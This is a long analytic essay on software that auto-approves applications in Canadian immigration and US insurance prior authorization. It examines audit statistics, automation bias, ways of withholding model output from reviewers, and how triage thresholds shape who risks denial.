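If an application passes the first layer, the learned rules assign it to one of three tiers. Tier 1 contains the simplest applications, such as those from returning travellers with a good record, and the software approves the eligibility of these applicants. Officers assess both eligibility and admissibility for Tiers 2 and 3. They also check admissibility in Tier 1 and make the final decision on every visitor visa, so an officer can still refuse an applicant whose eligibility the software approved.

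The officer can also overturn the software's approval, and IRCC (2022) lists this power among its safeguards. But Nalbandian found that officers had instructions not to revisit eligibility in Tier 1 unless relevant information came up during the admissibility check or passport verification. The department logs overrides of its work permit tools, but if the officers using them have similar instructions, few overrides would be weak evidence that the approvals are right.

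Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) says that routine applications move 87% faster. Its January 2022 release, which gave few details, applied that figure to assessing routine files. *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (IRCC, May 2022) applies it only to the eligibility assessment. The saving on the whole application must be smaller, because an officer still has to check admissibility. By May 2022, IRCC had spent about $15 million over five years on advanced analytics, mostly on salaries, hardware and software.

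### Where Canada uses it now

In spring 2021, the department extended automatic approval to spouses and partners applying from within Canada. In January 2022, it updated the models for China and India and added a third model for visitor visa applications from all other countries. In October 2022, it extended automatic approval to visitor records, which let visitors stay longer. In late 2023, it added work permits for International Experience Canada, a programme for young people from partner countries. In May 2024, it added spouses and partners applying from overseas.

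IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists these programmes and several others:

| Programme | What software can approve | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from outside Canada | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Visitor records | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Permanent residence for spouses and partners | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning |
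| Work permit extensions and post-graduation work permits | Eligibility | Officers |
| International Experience Canada work permits | Eligibility | Officers |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part of the application | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (a temporary measure) | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorization | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |

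The last two rows are exceptions to the usual assurance that an officer makes the final decision. An electronic travel authorization is a short online clearance for air travellers who don't need a visa. Software assesses eligibility and admissibility and issues the final approval for some of these applications and for some from Ukrainians. Both systems use only rules that officers wrote, so the department gives the most authority to software that isn't trained on past data. The travel authorization system has no published impact assessment, because the department built it before assessments became compulsory.

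The department has also developed a tool for students who want to extend their permits. Like most of the others, it approves only eligibility. The Open Government Portal lists 12 November 2025 as the release date of the tool's impact assessment.

### Instant approvals and faster awards

An insurer's instant approval involves less human review than most of Canada's automated immigration approvals. In a Canadian visitor visa case, an officer still opens the file to check admissibility and may notice a problem. When an insurer's software approves a scan or a course of therapy, the request is finished and nobody at the insurer needs to read it. Any mistake will go unnoticed unless the insurer audits its approvals or spots something odd in later claims.

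The volume figures given earlier measure different things. AHIP's 20% is the share of requests that its members said they approved in real time, while the insurers' 80% target for 2027 is a share of approvals, so the two can't be compared directly. Surescripts' figure covers only its own product, and the Mississippi agency's covers pharmacy authorizations that no provider requested. None of these figures shows how many of the automatic approvals were correct. A request approved in real time was answered quickly, but not necessarily by software alone.

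The US Social Security Administration uses a predictive model more cautiously in its Quick Disability Determinations process, which began in New England in 2006 and later went nationwide. The model scores new claims for disability benefits and flags those that are very likely to succeed and whose evidence should be easy to obtain. Examiners in state agencies decide the flagged claims ahead of others. If the evidence does not support a quick award, the claim returns to the ordinary process.

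The model therefore changes the order in which people decide claims but does not approve any. A wrong flag delays other claimants a little, whereas a wrong automatic award could commit the government to years of payments. The model is also easier to check this way, because a person decides every flagged claim and the agency can count how many end in an award. That count may overstate the model's accuracy, however, because examiners know which claims are flagged and some may look less hard for reasons to deny them.

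### Copying past decisions

A model trained on officers' decisions learns to predict those decisions, including the mistaken ones. Bellissimo (2022), in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, raised this concern in a brief to a parliamentary committee. He cited a report on focus groups with the department's employees, which found widespread internal references to certain African countries as "the dirty 30". If attitudes like that affected past decisions, software trained on those decisions could reproduce the bias when it identifies which applicants are routine.

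Software that can only approve would not refuse applicants from a country that officers used to distrust, but it would rarely approve them either. They would wait for an officer, while equally qualified applicants whom officers used to trust would get a quick answer on eligibility. Bellissimo does not show that the Canadian rules do this. Outsiders can't easily test it, because the department keeps the rules and the training data confidential. Rules that officers write by hand can carry the same prejudices, although a reviewer may spot them more easily in a list of twenty rules than in a large set of past decisions.

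One remedy is to learn from what people do after they are admitted. Nalbandian reports that the department tracks their adverse behaviour, and Bellissimo says it feeds data on "non-compliant" visitors back into the model. If a certain kind of Tier 1 visitor often overstays, the department can stop automatically approving that kind of application.

This feedback can help the department identify wrongful approvals but not wrongful denials. The department can observe when an admitted visitor fails to leave, but it never finds out whether someone it refused would have gone home on time. Bellissimo adds that nobody outside the department can check whether the judgments of non-compliance were biased.

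### Applicants who learn the rules

Once applicants know what gets a quick approval, some will lie to qualify. IRCC keeps its rules secret to prevent such fraud, but it has disclosed one example of a routine application, from a person whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years. Disclosing this does little harm, because applicants can't easily fake an earlier approval that the department can check in its own records.

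The source of the information a rule uses matters more here than keeping the rule secret. Applicants can easily adjust a self-declared bank balance or reason for travel. For work permits, the department also uses medical results from the examining doctor, enforcement records from the border agency and information from partner countries. A rule that depends on these sources is safer to publish than one that depends on what applicants say about themselves.

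Secrecy works less well for insurers, because physicians need to know the coverage criteria to meet them. Suppose the software approves physical therapy when the notes mention six weeks of failed home exercise. After a few months, nearly every request may mention it. Some physicians will be recording something they used to leave out, which makes the decision more accurate, while others will have copied a sentence that got an earlier request approved. The software receives the same words in both cases. Its approval rate would rise, and the insurer could mistake this for a sign that the software had improved.

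Random checks against the original medical records would help separate the two and would make false statements riskier. The department has a similar safeguard for International Experience Canada, where unusual patterns in the quality checks can trigger a review for abuse, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*.

### When the training data go stale

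A policy change can immediately make past approvals misleading as training data. Canada, for example, made significant changes to its international student programme in December 2023 and January 2024. An application that officers would have approved in 2022 might not qualify in 2025, so a model trained on the older files would learn to approve people who no longer meet the requirements.

Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), citing the official assessment, reported that the department dealt with this by building the model without data from before 2024. The model is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. It reportedly replaces an earlier automation project that the department discontinued.

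Discarding old data leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from, and uncommon but valid applications may not appear often enough for it to recognise them. Those applications would go to an officer, which is safer than a wrongful approval. Hand-written rules don't need new examples. Officers can rewrite them on the day a requirement changes, but they still have to notice every rule that the change affects.

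Stale data can also be a problem even when the law hasn't changed. The first visitor visa models were trained on decisions made before 2018, and the department reported updating them in January 2022, after the pandemic had disrupted travel for almost two years. Nalbandian says the department monitored trends to decide when to change the rules or retrain the models, so it may have made smaller changes in between. The river experiments showed that such monitoring can't rely on the model's own confidence.

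### Random audits

The department's main check on the visitor visa system was a daily blind sample. The department sent 10% of Tier 1 applications to officers for a full review without telling them that the software had already found the applicants eligible. It then compared the officers' decisions with the software's. According to Nalbandian, the department aimed for 99% agreement and achieved it from launch until 19 February 2020.

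Blinding matters because an officer who knew about the approval might go along with it. The sample also provides new human decisions for retraining. Without it, the department's recent Tier 1 files would contain only the software's eligibility approvals, and a new model trained on them would learn to reproduce the old one's decisions. Because the audit measures whether the software agrees with officers, it counts an approval as correct when both make the same mistake.

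An audit can also be much smaller than 10% and still be useful. Suppose an insurer has experts review 300 randomly chosen automatic approvals, and they find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since a small sample can miss rare errors. If the error rate is *e*, each approval has a 1 − *e* chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 are correct is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰.

| True error rate | Chance of finding no errors in 300 |
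|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a sample with no errors would occur only 5% of the time. For a sample of 300, setting (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *e* = 0.99%, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 approvals without an error. With 3 errors in 300 (99% agreement), the upper bound rises to about 2.6%. Canada's daily samples probably added up to far more than 300 files, so chance is less of a concern there than mistakes the officers share.

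The invented insurer approves 600 requests a day automatically, so a 1% error rate would mean 6 wrongful approvals a day. At the earlier price of 1,000 each, these would cost 6,000 a day, while having people review all 600 requests would cost 30,000 at 50 per review. The audit is a one-time cost of 15,000, and even at the highest error rate within its bound, automatic approval would cost less than full review.

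That conclusion depends on how the insurer runs the audit. If it picks files that are quick to check, the formula no longer applies. If its experts catch only 90% of wrongful approvals, the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.1%. The bound also applies only to approvals issued during the audit, and a new treatment or policy could change the error rate later.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group of cases. Suppose 2% of automatic approvals use a new form that the software misreads, and 20% of those approvals are wrong. These errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample of 300 approvals would include about six that use the form, and would have a 30% chance of including none of the errors. The insurer would do better to sample each new form, treatment or type of applicant separately, and to audit more heavily after every change.

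When an audit finds a wrongful approval, the organisation needs to know which rule produced it and how many other cases that rule approved. The records for Canada's work permit tools make this possible because they show which version of the system was used for each decision. The department can suspend the faulty rule, send similar applications to officers while it investigates, and review earlier approvals.

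### What an approval audit cannot find

An audit of approvals can't detect a wrongful denial, because every case in the sample was approved. At the invented insurer, software correctly approves 600 requests a day. Reviewers decide the other 400, of which 300 deserve approval. If they wrongly deny 2% of those 300, six patients a day lose coverage, and at 20% the number rises to sixty. An audit of the 600 automatic approvals would find no errors in either case.

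A stricter approval threshold can improve the audit result while increasing the number of wrongful denials. Suppose the insurer lets the software approve only the 300 safest requests. The audit will still be clean, but reviewers now decide 600 valid requests instead of 300. At a 2% error rate, they wrongly deny twelve patients a day instead of six.

Official and press accounts tend to miss that a sample of approvals can't show how the software affects the applications it leaves to officers. IRCC reasons that its work permit tools cause no negative impacts because they neither make nor recommend refusals, and its quality checks test whether officers agree with the tools' positive decisions. Immigration News Canada tells students that a mistake by the software would probably mean a delay, not an unjust refusal. Testing either claim would require evidence about the applications left to officers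 and what the officers did with them.

To find wrongful denials, an organisation has to sample denials. A second reviewer can decide each sampled case again without knowing the first outcome. If the insurer's reviewers also miss 10% of invalid requests, they issue 90 correct denials a day. Six wrongful denials a day would bring the daily total to 96, and a random sample of 300 denials would contain about 19 wrongful ones. With 60 wrongful denials a day, the sample would contain about 120.

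Even this audit will miss some mistaken denials. If the physician's office left out a page, the second reviewer will read the same incomplete file and may well deny the request again. To catch the mistake, the auditor would have to ask the office for the page.

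## Withholding model output from reviewers who can deny

Output withholding means hiding some or all of a model's output from reviewers before they decide. Software that has no power to deny a request can still lead a reviewer to deny it, so an organisation may withhold output to try to prevent some mistaken denials. An audit finds such mistakes after the patient has received the refusal.

### How output changes a judgment

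Suppose the insurer covers fourteen sessions of physical therapy only after six weeks of home exercise. The patient did the exercises, but the physician mentioned them in a single line on page nine of the notes, and the model missed it. The mistake can reach the reviewer in any of five forms:

| Output | On the reviewer's screen | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Deny" | The reviewer checks whether a denial is defensible, not whether the patient qualifies |
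| Score | "80% likely to warrant denial" | The reviewer starts from a high number and moves too little from it |
| Risk flag | "Home exercise not documented" | The reviewer looks for confirmation of one weak point |
| Written summary | Three tidy paragraphs without the exercises | Nothing on the screen hints at the omission |
| Highlighted passage | A sentence about the pain easing | The words are genuine, but the reviewer skims everything around them |

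A reviewer who reads the whole file will probably find the line on page nine. But automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Because of it, some reviewers will stop reading before page nine, since the output seems to have settled the matter, and others will see the line and deny anyway.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever one reads first and, often, to adjust too little in light of later information. This is why Mello and colleagues are concerned about AI-generated summaries. A score can also mislead because it already reflects the apparent lack of home exercise. A reviewer who sees the score and then fails to find the exercises may think that two sources agree, when both depend on the same gap.

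A reviewer under pressure to agree can privately disagree with the model and still sign the denial, because overriding it may mean writing an explanation or falling behind on the day's files. Stanford Health Policy reports researchers' concern that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to check AI recommendations properly. Redesigning the screen won't give reviewers more time, expertise or reason to check.

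Output can also support a denial without recommending one. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, described the case of Walter, a nursing home patient. An algorithm from NaviHealth, a company that manages nursing home care for insurers, estimated that she would stay 16.6 days. Two days before payment was denied, a NaviHealth medical director cited the estimate when asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A prediction of how long a patient will stay is weak evidence that she has recovered, though the director might have reached the same conclusion from Walter's chart alone.

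### Experiments with and without AI output

The study closest to insurance review comes from Headway, an American network of mental health providers that audits therapists' notes from first appointments. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten auditors, all licensed therapists, who marked each note as pass or fail on 13 items, such as whether the therapist had recorded any history of trauma. From April to July 2025, the auditors marked 9,711 notes without AI. In August and September, they marked another 2,677 with a language model's pass-or-fail recommendations and reasons on the screen.

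The average pass rate rose by about 2%, but changes for individual auditors ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The large changes, in both directions, came on items where auditors agreed with the model more than 90% of the time, and pass rates hardly changed on items where they agreed less often. Auditors passed more notes on trauma history and self-harm history, and far fewer on whether the treatment plan was evidence-based.

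Nobody independently established the right answers, so we can't tell whether the auditors became more or less accurate. Therapists can mention trauma in several parts of a note, and the model may have pointed to passages that auditors used to miss. The auditors may also have stopped checking. The study was not randomised, the notes differed between the two periods, and a fail led to further training for the therapist, not a payment denial. Still, AI summaries can affect an insurer's decisions even if its overall denial rate stays flat after it introduces them, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

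*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested output that the researchers knew was wrong. Nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings wrongly identified harmless variations in the blood vessels as aneurysms, which is similar to showing a reviewer a false flag for grounds for denial. Inexperienced readers rated such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with the false markings. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

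A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had found that experience gave less protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

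| Readers | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and with a false marking | Mammograms rated correctly, with a correct and a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% and 23.3% | 79.7% and 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% and 46.7% | 81.3% and 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% and 63.3% | 82.3% and 45.5% |

The two columns measure different things. In the mammography experiment, the higher figures come from readings with correct advice, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The drop therefore includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, so it overstates the harm compared with no advice. The aneurysm study compares readings with and without AI, but 30 readings per group suggests only about three people in each. That is too few experts to conclude that expertise gives full protection.

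Neither study involved insurance files. Software that is wrong 12 times in 40 is also less accurate than an insurer would knowingly buy. More accurate software would mislead reviewers less often, but reviewers who rarely see it make mistakes may check it less. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent AI writing inspires more trust than it deserves. This would matter for written summaries, but the review found no study that tested it directly.

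### No comparison of denial rates

In a January 2026 *Health Affairs* study of insurers' AI, Mello and colleagues drew on existing research, vendors' websites and their own ethical assessments at Stanford's hospitals. Those assessments covered tools that help hospitals submit requests, so they provide no direct evidence about insurers' reviewers. Some of the hospital staff knew very little about how generative AI works or where it goes wrong, and the researchers suspect the same is true of insurers' claims staff.

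Stanford researchers wrote that no study had compared denials, or denials later reversed on appeal, in reviews with and without AI, Becker's reported in *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much AI has contributed to rising denial rates. The researchers also wanted to know how long human reviewers spend on the files they deny, which insurers have not disclosed.

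No such comparison appears to have come out since. The closest new evidence is about WISeR, a pilot that encourages the use of AI. In January 2026, it introduced prior authorization for 41 services in traditional Medicare in six states. Neprash and Barnett compared those states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% over six months and the other services by 19.5%.

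The pilot introduced prior authorization and AI together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also counts services delivered, not denials, and some physicians may have stopped submitting requests. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' argument that a clinician's signature is too weak a protection against automation bias when workloads are heavy. The pilot's results neither support nor refute this argument.

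Another possible comparison is between denial rates at naviHealth and at other Medicare Advantage contractors. Federal inspectors found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing care, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. But a difference in denial rates could come from the contractors' staff, instructions or patients as easily as from the algorithm.

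An insurer could settle the question for its own reviewers by showing them the model's output on a random half of the residual queue. The hypothetical insurer has 300 valid requests a day in that queue, so each half would contain about 3,000 valid requests over 20 working days. If reviewers wrongly deny 2% of these without the output and 4% with it, there would be 60 wrongful denials in one half and 120 in the other, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. To find them, experts would have to re-decide about 2,000 denied requests, which would cost 100,000 at 50 each. Wrongful denials, at the earlier figure of 20,000 each, would cost the insurer more than that in a single day.

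### Hiding everything

The simplest form of withholding is to give the reviewer only the file, as the physician's office sent it. Reviewers can't anchor on a summary they never see or feel obliged to agree with a recommendation they don't know about. Mello and colleagues recommend something close to this for complex requests. They base their case on existing research about bias, and no published experiment seems to have tested the approach on insurance reviewers.

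Hiding all model output from reviewers also gives the organisation decisions that the model has not influenced. Mello and colleagues warn that a model can learn from which of its outputs people accept. If reviewers accept a wrong output, they reinforce the mistake, and the model may repeat it on the next file. Canada's blind sample of visitor visa applications prevented a similar feedback loop for approvals.

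Reviewers who don't see the model's output must find page nine themselves, which takes longer, and some will miss it where a simple search would have found it. The invented insurer's reviewers make six wrongful denials a day without any model output. Withholding output can stop the model from adding to those six, but it can't reduce them.

Reviewers can also learn about hidden output indirectly. A nurse who has read the model's summary may write "no home exercise" in her notes before passing the file to the physician who can deny it. A manager may compare each reviewer's decisions with the hidden recommendations and ask about the disagreements, after which reviewers will start guessing what the model recommended. An organisation that wants to hide everything therefore has to keep the output from the reviewer's colleagues and supervisors as well. Even then, the reviewer can infer from a file's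 presence in the queue that the software did not approve it.

### Hiding the recommendation but showing the facts

A compromise is to have software extract the diagnosis, dates and past treatments, link each to the page where it appears, and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. The reviewer then has no answer to adopt and still avoids some searching. But the reviewer also loses a second opinion on how the facts fit the criteria, which may matter most in the complicated cases that reach the queue.

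Showing reviewers the facts a model has extracted, but not its recommendation, fails when the choice of facts favours a denial. A list of five missing items, for example, is effectively a recommendation to deny. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, a commentary on the WISeR pilot, notes that vendors can use algorithms to extract documentation and flag requests where key elements appear to be missing. The algorithm can then become the "default gatekeeper", even though a clinician makes the final decision.

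At Headway, the model had to search each note for certain safety items and record when it found nothing. That is a sensible precaution against invented evidence, but a busy reviewer may read "nothing found" as "this did not happen". If an insurer receives incomplete faxes, its display should show how many pages the model searched and prompt the reviewer to ask for missing records. Showing the same fields in the same order for every request would also keep reviewers from inferring the model's assessment from the layout.

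For work permit applications from people already in Canada, IRCC gives officers a spreadsheet showing both key information extracted from each application and the tier the software assigned it. The department describes this presentation as neutral, trains officers not to let the tier influence them, and tells them in the user manual that tiers provide no guidance on an applicant's risk.

That last instruction is hard to believe, because known admissibility concerns are among the criteria used to sort applications. The tier therefore contains some information about risk, and an experienced officer will probably realise this. The Government of Canada's *Using technology responsibly* says in general terms that the department checks how it displays information to decision makers for possible bias, but includes no results. Removing the tier from the spreadsheet would be a stronger safeguard than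 asking officers to ignore it.

### Hiding the model's rules

Canada's tool for International Experience Canada work permits is an example of withholding the rules from reviewers without necessarily withholding the result. As with visitor visas, officers still check admissibility after the software approves eligibility.

Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, carried out the peer review that Canadian policy required. They worked from documents that the immigration department (IRCC) supplied, including the tool's logic, impact assessment and monitoring plan. According to IRCC's summary, they found the tool highly accurate and easy to interpret, and had no significant concerns about its use.

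They did recommend that the department state more clearly who would audit the tool and respond to concerns, and that it explain how it would keep officers from relying too heavily on the tool's output. An officer who knows that an application has automatically passed the eligibility check may be less strict about admissibility and the final decision. The eligibility and admissibility checks cover different things, so a pass on eligibility is no reason to look less carefully for a criminal record.

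The department answered with three measures:

- **Training.** A few staff tried the tool before launch, checked its output and reported problems. The whole processing team then received a recorded training session before the launch on 7 November 2023.
- **A manual without the rules.** The user manual explains the tool but omits the rules that it uses to sort applications, specifically to reduce automation bias.
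- **Random manual assessments.** Twice a week, the system selects a random sample of applications for staff to assess fully by hand.

It also clarified who was responsible for monitoring and promised weekly statistics, which could become less frequent after three months if results met expectations.

Hiding the rules from officers can help keep them focused on the legal requirements. If officers knew that one rule approves people who have visited Canada before, they might start to count a first visit against an applicant, although the law doesn't require an earlier one. But officers who don't know the rules can't notice when one gives a wrong result, and they may assume that the tool checked more than it did. Officers who see enough results may also work out some of the rules.

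The measure doesn't directly address the reviewers' warning, which was about officers knowing that an application had passed. An officer can know this without knowing why. Training may not be reliable protection either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

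The random assessments could help more, since they keep officers in practice and can reveal wrong eligibility approvals. The department's summary doesn't specify whether the staff doing them know the tool's result. Even if they don't know it, a full assessment of one application can't show how strictly another officer checked admissibility on a different application. To test whether the automatic pass affects that check, the department could hide the pass on a random share of applications and compare how often officers find admissibility problems when they can and can't see it.

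The peer reviewers worried about leniency, which leads to wrongful approvals. In its reply, the department also mentions the opposite risk, that officers might refuse more of the applications that did not receive an automatic pass. The department believes the same measures will reduce this risk too, but it gives no refusal rates from before or after the launch.

### Judging first

The reviewer can also read the file, record a decision, and only then see the model's output. This order prevents anchoring on the output during the first reading and is already common in medicine. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) mentions one chest X-ray product, used at hundreds of institutions in 13 countries, that gives its advice after the physician's initial reading.

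There is little evidence that withholding model output from reviewers leads to better final decisions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Their rating changes were split fairly evenly between cases where the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, cases where they trusted it more than their own first judgment, and cases where the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

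Making an initial judgment therefore did not stop the trainees from deferring to the AI moments later. Some of their changes were probably improvements, such as those that followed a highlighted finding. The study did not test whether trainees who saw the output from the start would have done worse, which an organisation would need to know before relying on this method.

Judging first can also make reviewers defend a denial against good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues simulated a heart specialist who was 97.5% confident about every patient but diagnosed only 60% of women correctly. Advice helped only when it was accurate and stated with enough confidence to overcome the specialist's own. Judging first also takes more time, since every disagreement requires a second look, and a reviewer under pressure may enter a careless first answer to see the output sooner.

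The record is useful even if the effect on decisions is small. If the reviewer has to name the unmet criterion and the pages that support the denial, a careless first answer is easier to spot. The organisation can also count how many approvals turn into denials after reviewers see the output, and have experts check those cases. That would provide some of the evidence on AI's effect on denials that insurers have not published. An insurer could also require a second reviewer for any change from approval to denial, while letting reviewers change a denial to an approval on their own.

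### Showing only output that favours approval

Suppose the reviewer has missed page nine and is about to deny the therapy, but this time the model has found the line about home exercise. If the insurer withholds the output, the patient loses coverage even though the insurer's system had already found the evidence that would have secured it. This is the best argument against withholding, and it gets stronger as models improve.

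Showing reviewers all the output would recover that help, but wrong advice could also mislead them. Say the model recognises 70% of the 300 valid requests in the invented insurer's queue as valid and wrongly recommends denying the other 90. The software deferred these requests because they were hard, so 70% is not especially pessimistic. Reviewers working alone would wrongly deny about 4 of the 210 that the model recognises. If its correct advice prevents half of these errors, it spares about 2 patients a day a wrongful denial. But if its wrong advice changes the reviewer's mind on 3% of the other 90, it causes nearly 3 wrongful denials a day. In the aneurysm experiment, false markings shifted 12 of the inexperienced readers' 30 ratings, far more than 3%.

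One-sided advice is meant to keep the benefit of model output while avoiding the harm. The reviewer may see output that supports approval, such as "page nine mentions home exercise", but never output that supports denial, such as "no home exercise found". A mistake in the output could then cause a wrongful approval, but it could not suggest a ground for denial.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested something similar with data on heart disease patients, counting a missed disease as three times as bad as a false alarm. The missed disease corresponds to a wrongful denial, since it is the worse error. A program simulated the experts, diagnosing younger patients with the disease at 60% accuracy and everyone else at 95%. It accepted or rejected advice using a formula that made it 1.5 times as likely to accept a suggestion of disease and half as likely to accept a suggestion that a patient was healthy.

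One advisor gave advice on every patient. The other stayed silent when its advice was unlikely to reduce the cost of the final decisions. The researchers did not tell the second advisor to favour one side, but with these costs it almost always suggested a disease that the expert had missed and rarely disputed one that the expert had found. The results they report imply the following numbers per 100 patients:

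| | Expert alone | With advice on every patient | With selective, nearly one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | 10.4 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| False alarms | 2.2 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| All errors | 12.6 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| Total cost (a miss counts 3) | 33.4 | 33.2 | 21.0 |

Selective advice reduced the expert's weighted error by more than a third, although the total number of errors rose. It prevented about seven misses and added nine or ten false alarms, which is a net benefit if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Advice on every patient had almost no overall benefit. Among older patients with the disease, it nearly doubled the number of misses, because the expert sometimes withdrew a correct diagnosis in response. The equivalent in insurance is a reviewer who denies a request they would have approved without the model's advice.

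The simulation leaves out how real reviewers would respond. Its simulated expert was especially willing to accept advice that warned of the costlier error. An insurance reviewer whose employer wants to cut spending may instead ignore suggestions to approve.

Real reviewers would also notice when the model showed them nothing. Suppose the invented insurer's model finds support for approval in 70% of the valid requests in the queue and, by mistake, in 10% of the invalid ones. Reviewers would see supporting evidence on 220 requests and nothing on the other 180. Half of those 180 deserve denial, compared with a quarter of the whole queue. A reviewer who learned this could treat a blank screen as a recommendation to deny, which would make wrongful denial more likely for the 90 valid requests among the 180.

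The insurer can avoid most of this problem by combining one-sided advice with judging first. The reviewer decides alone, and the model's evidence appears only if the reviewer intends to deny and the model has found support for approval. With the error rates used earlier, reviewers would intend to deny 96 requests a day, 90 of them correctly. The model would produce evidence against about 4 of the 6 wrongful denials and 9 of the correct ones. Suppose reviewers change their minds in half of these cases:

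| Per day | Without advice | With advice against intended denials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials, at 20,000 each | 6 | 3.9 |
| Wrongful approvals, at 1,000 each | 10 | 14.5 |
| Total cost of errors | 130,000 | 92,500 |

As in the simulation, total errors rise but their cost falls. The 13 or so second looks would add only about 660 at the usual price of a review. A blank screen would now appear after the decision, so it couldn't cause the denial, but it might reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have checked again.

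The estimate assumes that the model and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. But if a page is missing from the file, neither will see it. A model trained on the same reviewers' past denials will also often reproduce their wrongful denials.

Partial denials also make it harder to decide when to withhold output. Output that supports ten of the fourteen therapy sessions helps the patient if the reviewer was about to refuse them all, but hurts the patient if the reviewer was about to approve all fourteen. The software should therefore wait until the reviewer has recorded a number, and show its evidence only if it supports more sessions than that.

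## How the model can still affect denials

Even if an insurer hides every score, flag and summary from its reviewers, the software still determines which files they read. It therefore affects who is at risk of a denial, although it never issues or suggests one.

### Which requests get read

EviCore, a company owned by Cigna, reviews requests for insurers that cover about 100 million people. Its algorithm can approve a request but can't deny one. Nurses and doctors read the rest, and only a doctor can issue a denial. Some insiders call the algorithm "the dial", according to ProPublica, which investigated the company with the Capitol Forum. Former employees said the algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval. EviCore can increase denials by raising the score below which requests go to human review, for example from 75% to 95%, or reduce them by lowering it.

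Suppose 200 requests a day score between 75% and 95%, with an average of 85%. If the approval threshold is 75%, software approves them all. If it is 95%, people review them instead, and if the scores are accurate, they deny 15%, or 30 a day, without having become any stricter. Some or all of those denials may be correct, because the score predicts what reviewers will decide, not whether they will be right.

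The former employees' account of why EviCore changed the threshold is troubling, because thresholds should depend on the costs of the two errors. Several said that EviCore adjusted the algorithm when the company wasn't saving insurers enough to justify its contracts, and that it loosened the setting when doctors or employers complained. Under some contracts, EviCore keeps part of the savings. Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams handling algorithms and contracts work separately from the reviewers. That separation doesn't answer the allegation, since those teams could change the threshold without contacting reviewers.

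The account rests mostly on anonymous sources. EviCore fully or partly denied almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, compared with a denial rate of about 7% in Medicare Advantage, but the dial may not explain the difference because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures.

In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter makes the more general criticism that although AI does not click the deny button, technology "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". She objects that providers can't see what the software checks for, not that the reviewing physicians are biased. Providers must therefore either pay for extra documentation that may not help or accept a higher risk of denial.

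Sutter is vice president of payer strategy at Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for providers, so her employer gains when insurers approve more, and probably also when providers need help with opaque rules. Ensemble does not oppose automation, and she says its work with one national insurer on automated radiology requests has had a 92% success rate.

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied. Cigna and Aetna say they never use it to deny care. Software can select a request for review without deciding it, so these statements about denials are consistent with Sutter. DeVeydt's statement also covers approvals, so it is wrong for any request that software approves by itself.

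Whether sorting harms patients depends on the alternative. If people would otherwise read all 1,000 of the invented insurer's daily requests, sorting spares 600 patients the risk of a reviewer's mistake. Choosing 400 requests at random would be worse than sorting, because reviewers would see only about 40 of the 100 requests that deserve denial, and 360 valid requests instead of 300. But a random choice would spread the risk evenly, whereas sorting can send the same kinds of patient to reviewers every time, such as those who have unusual conditions or whose physicians write brief notes.

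### What a place in the queue tells a reviewer

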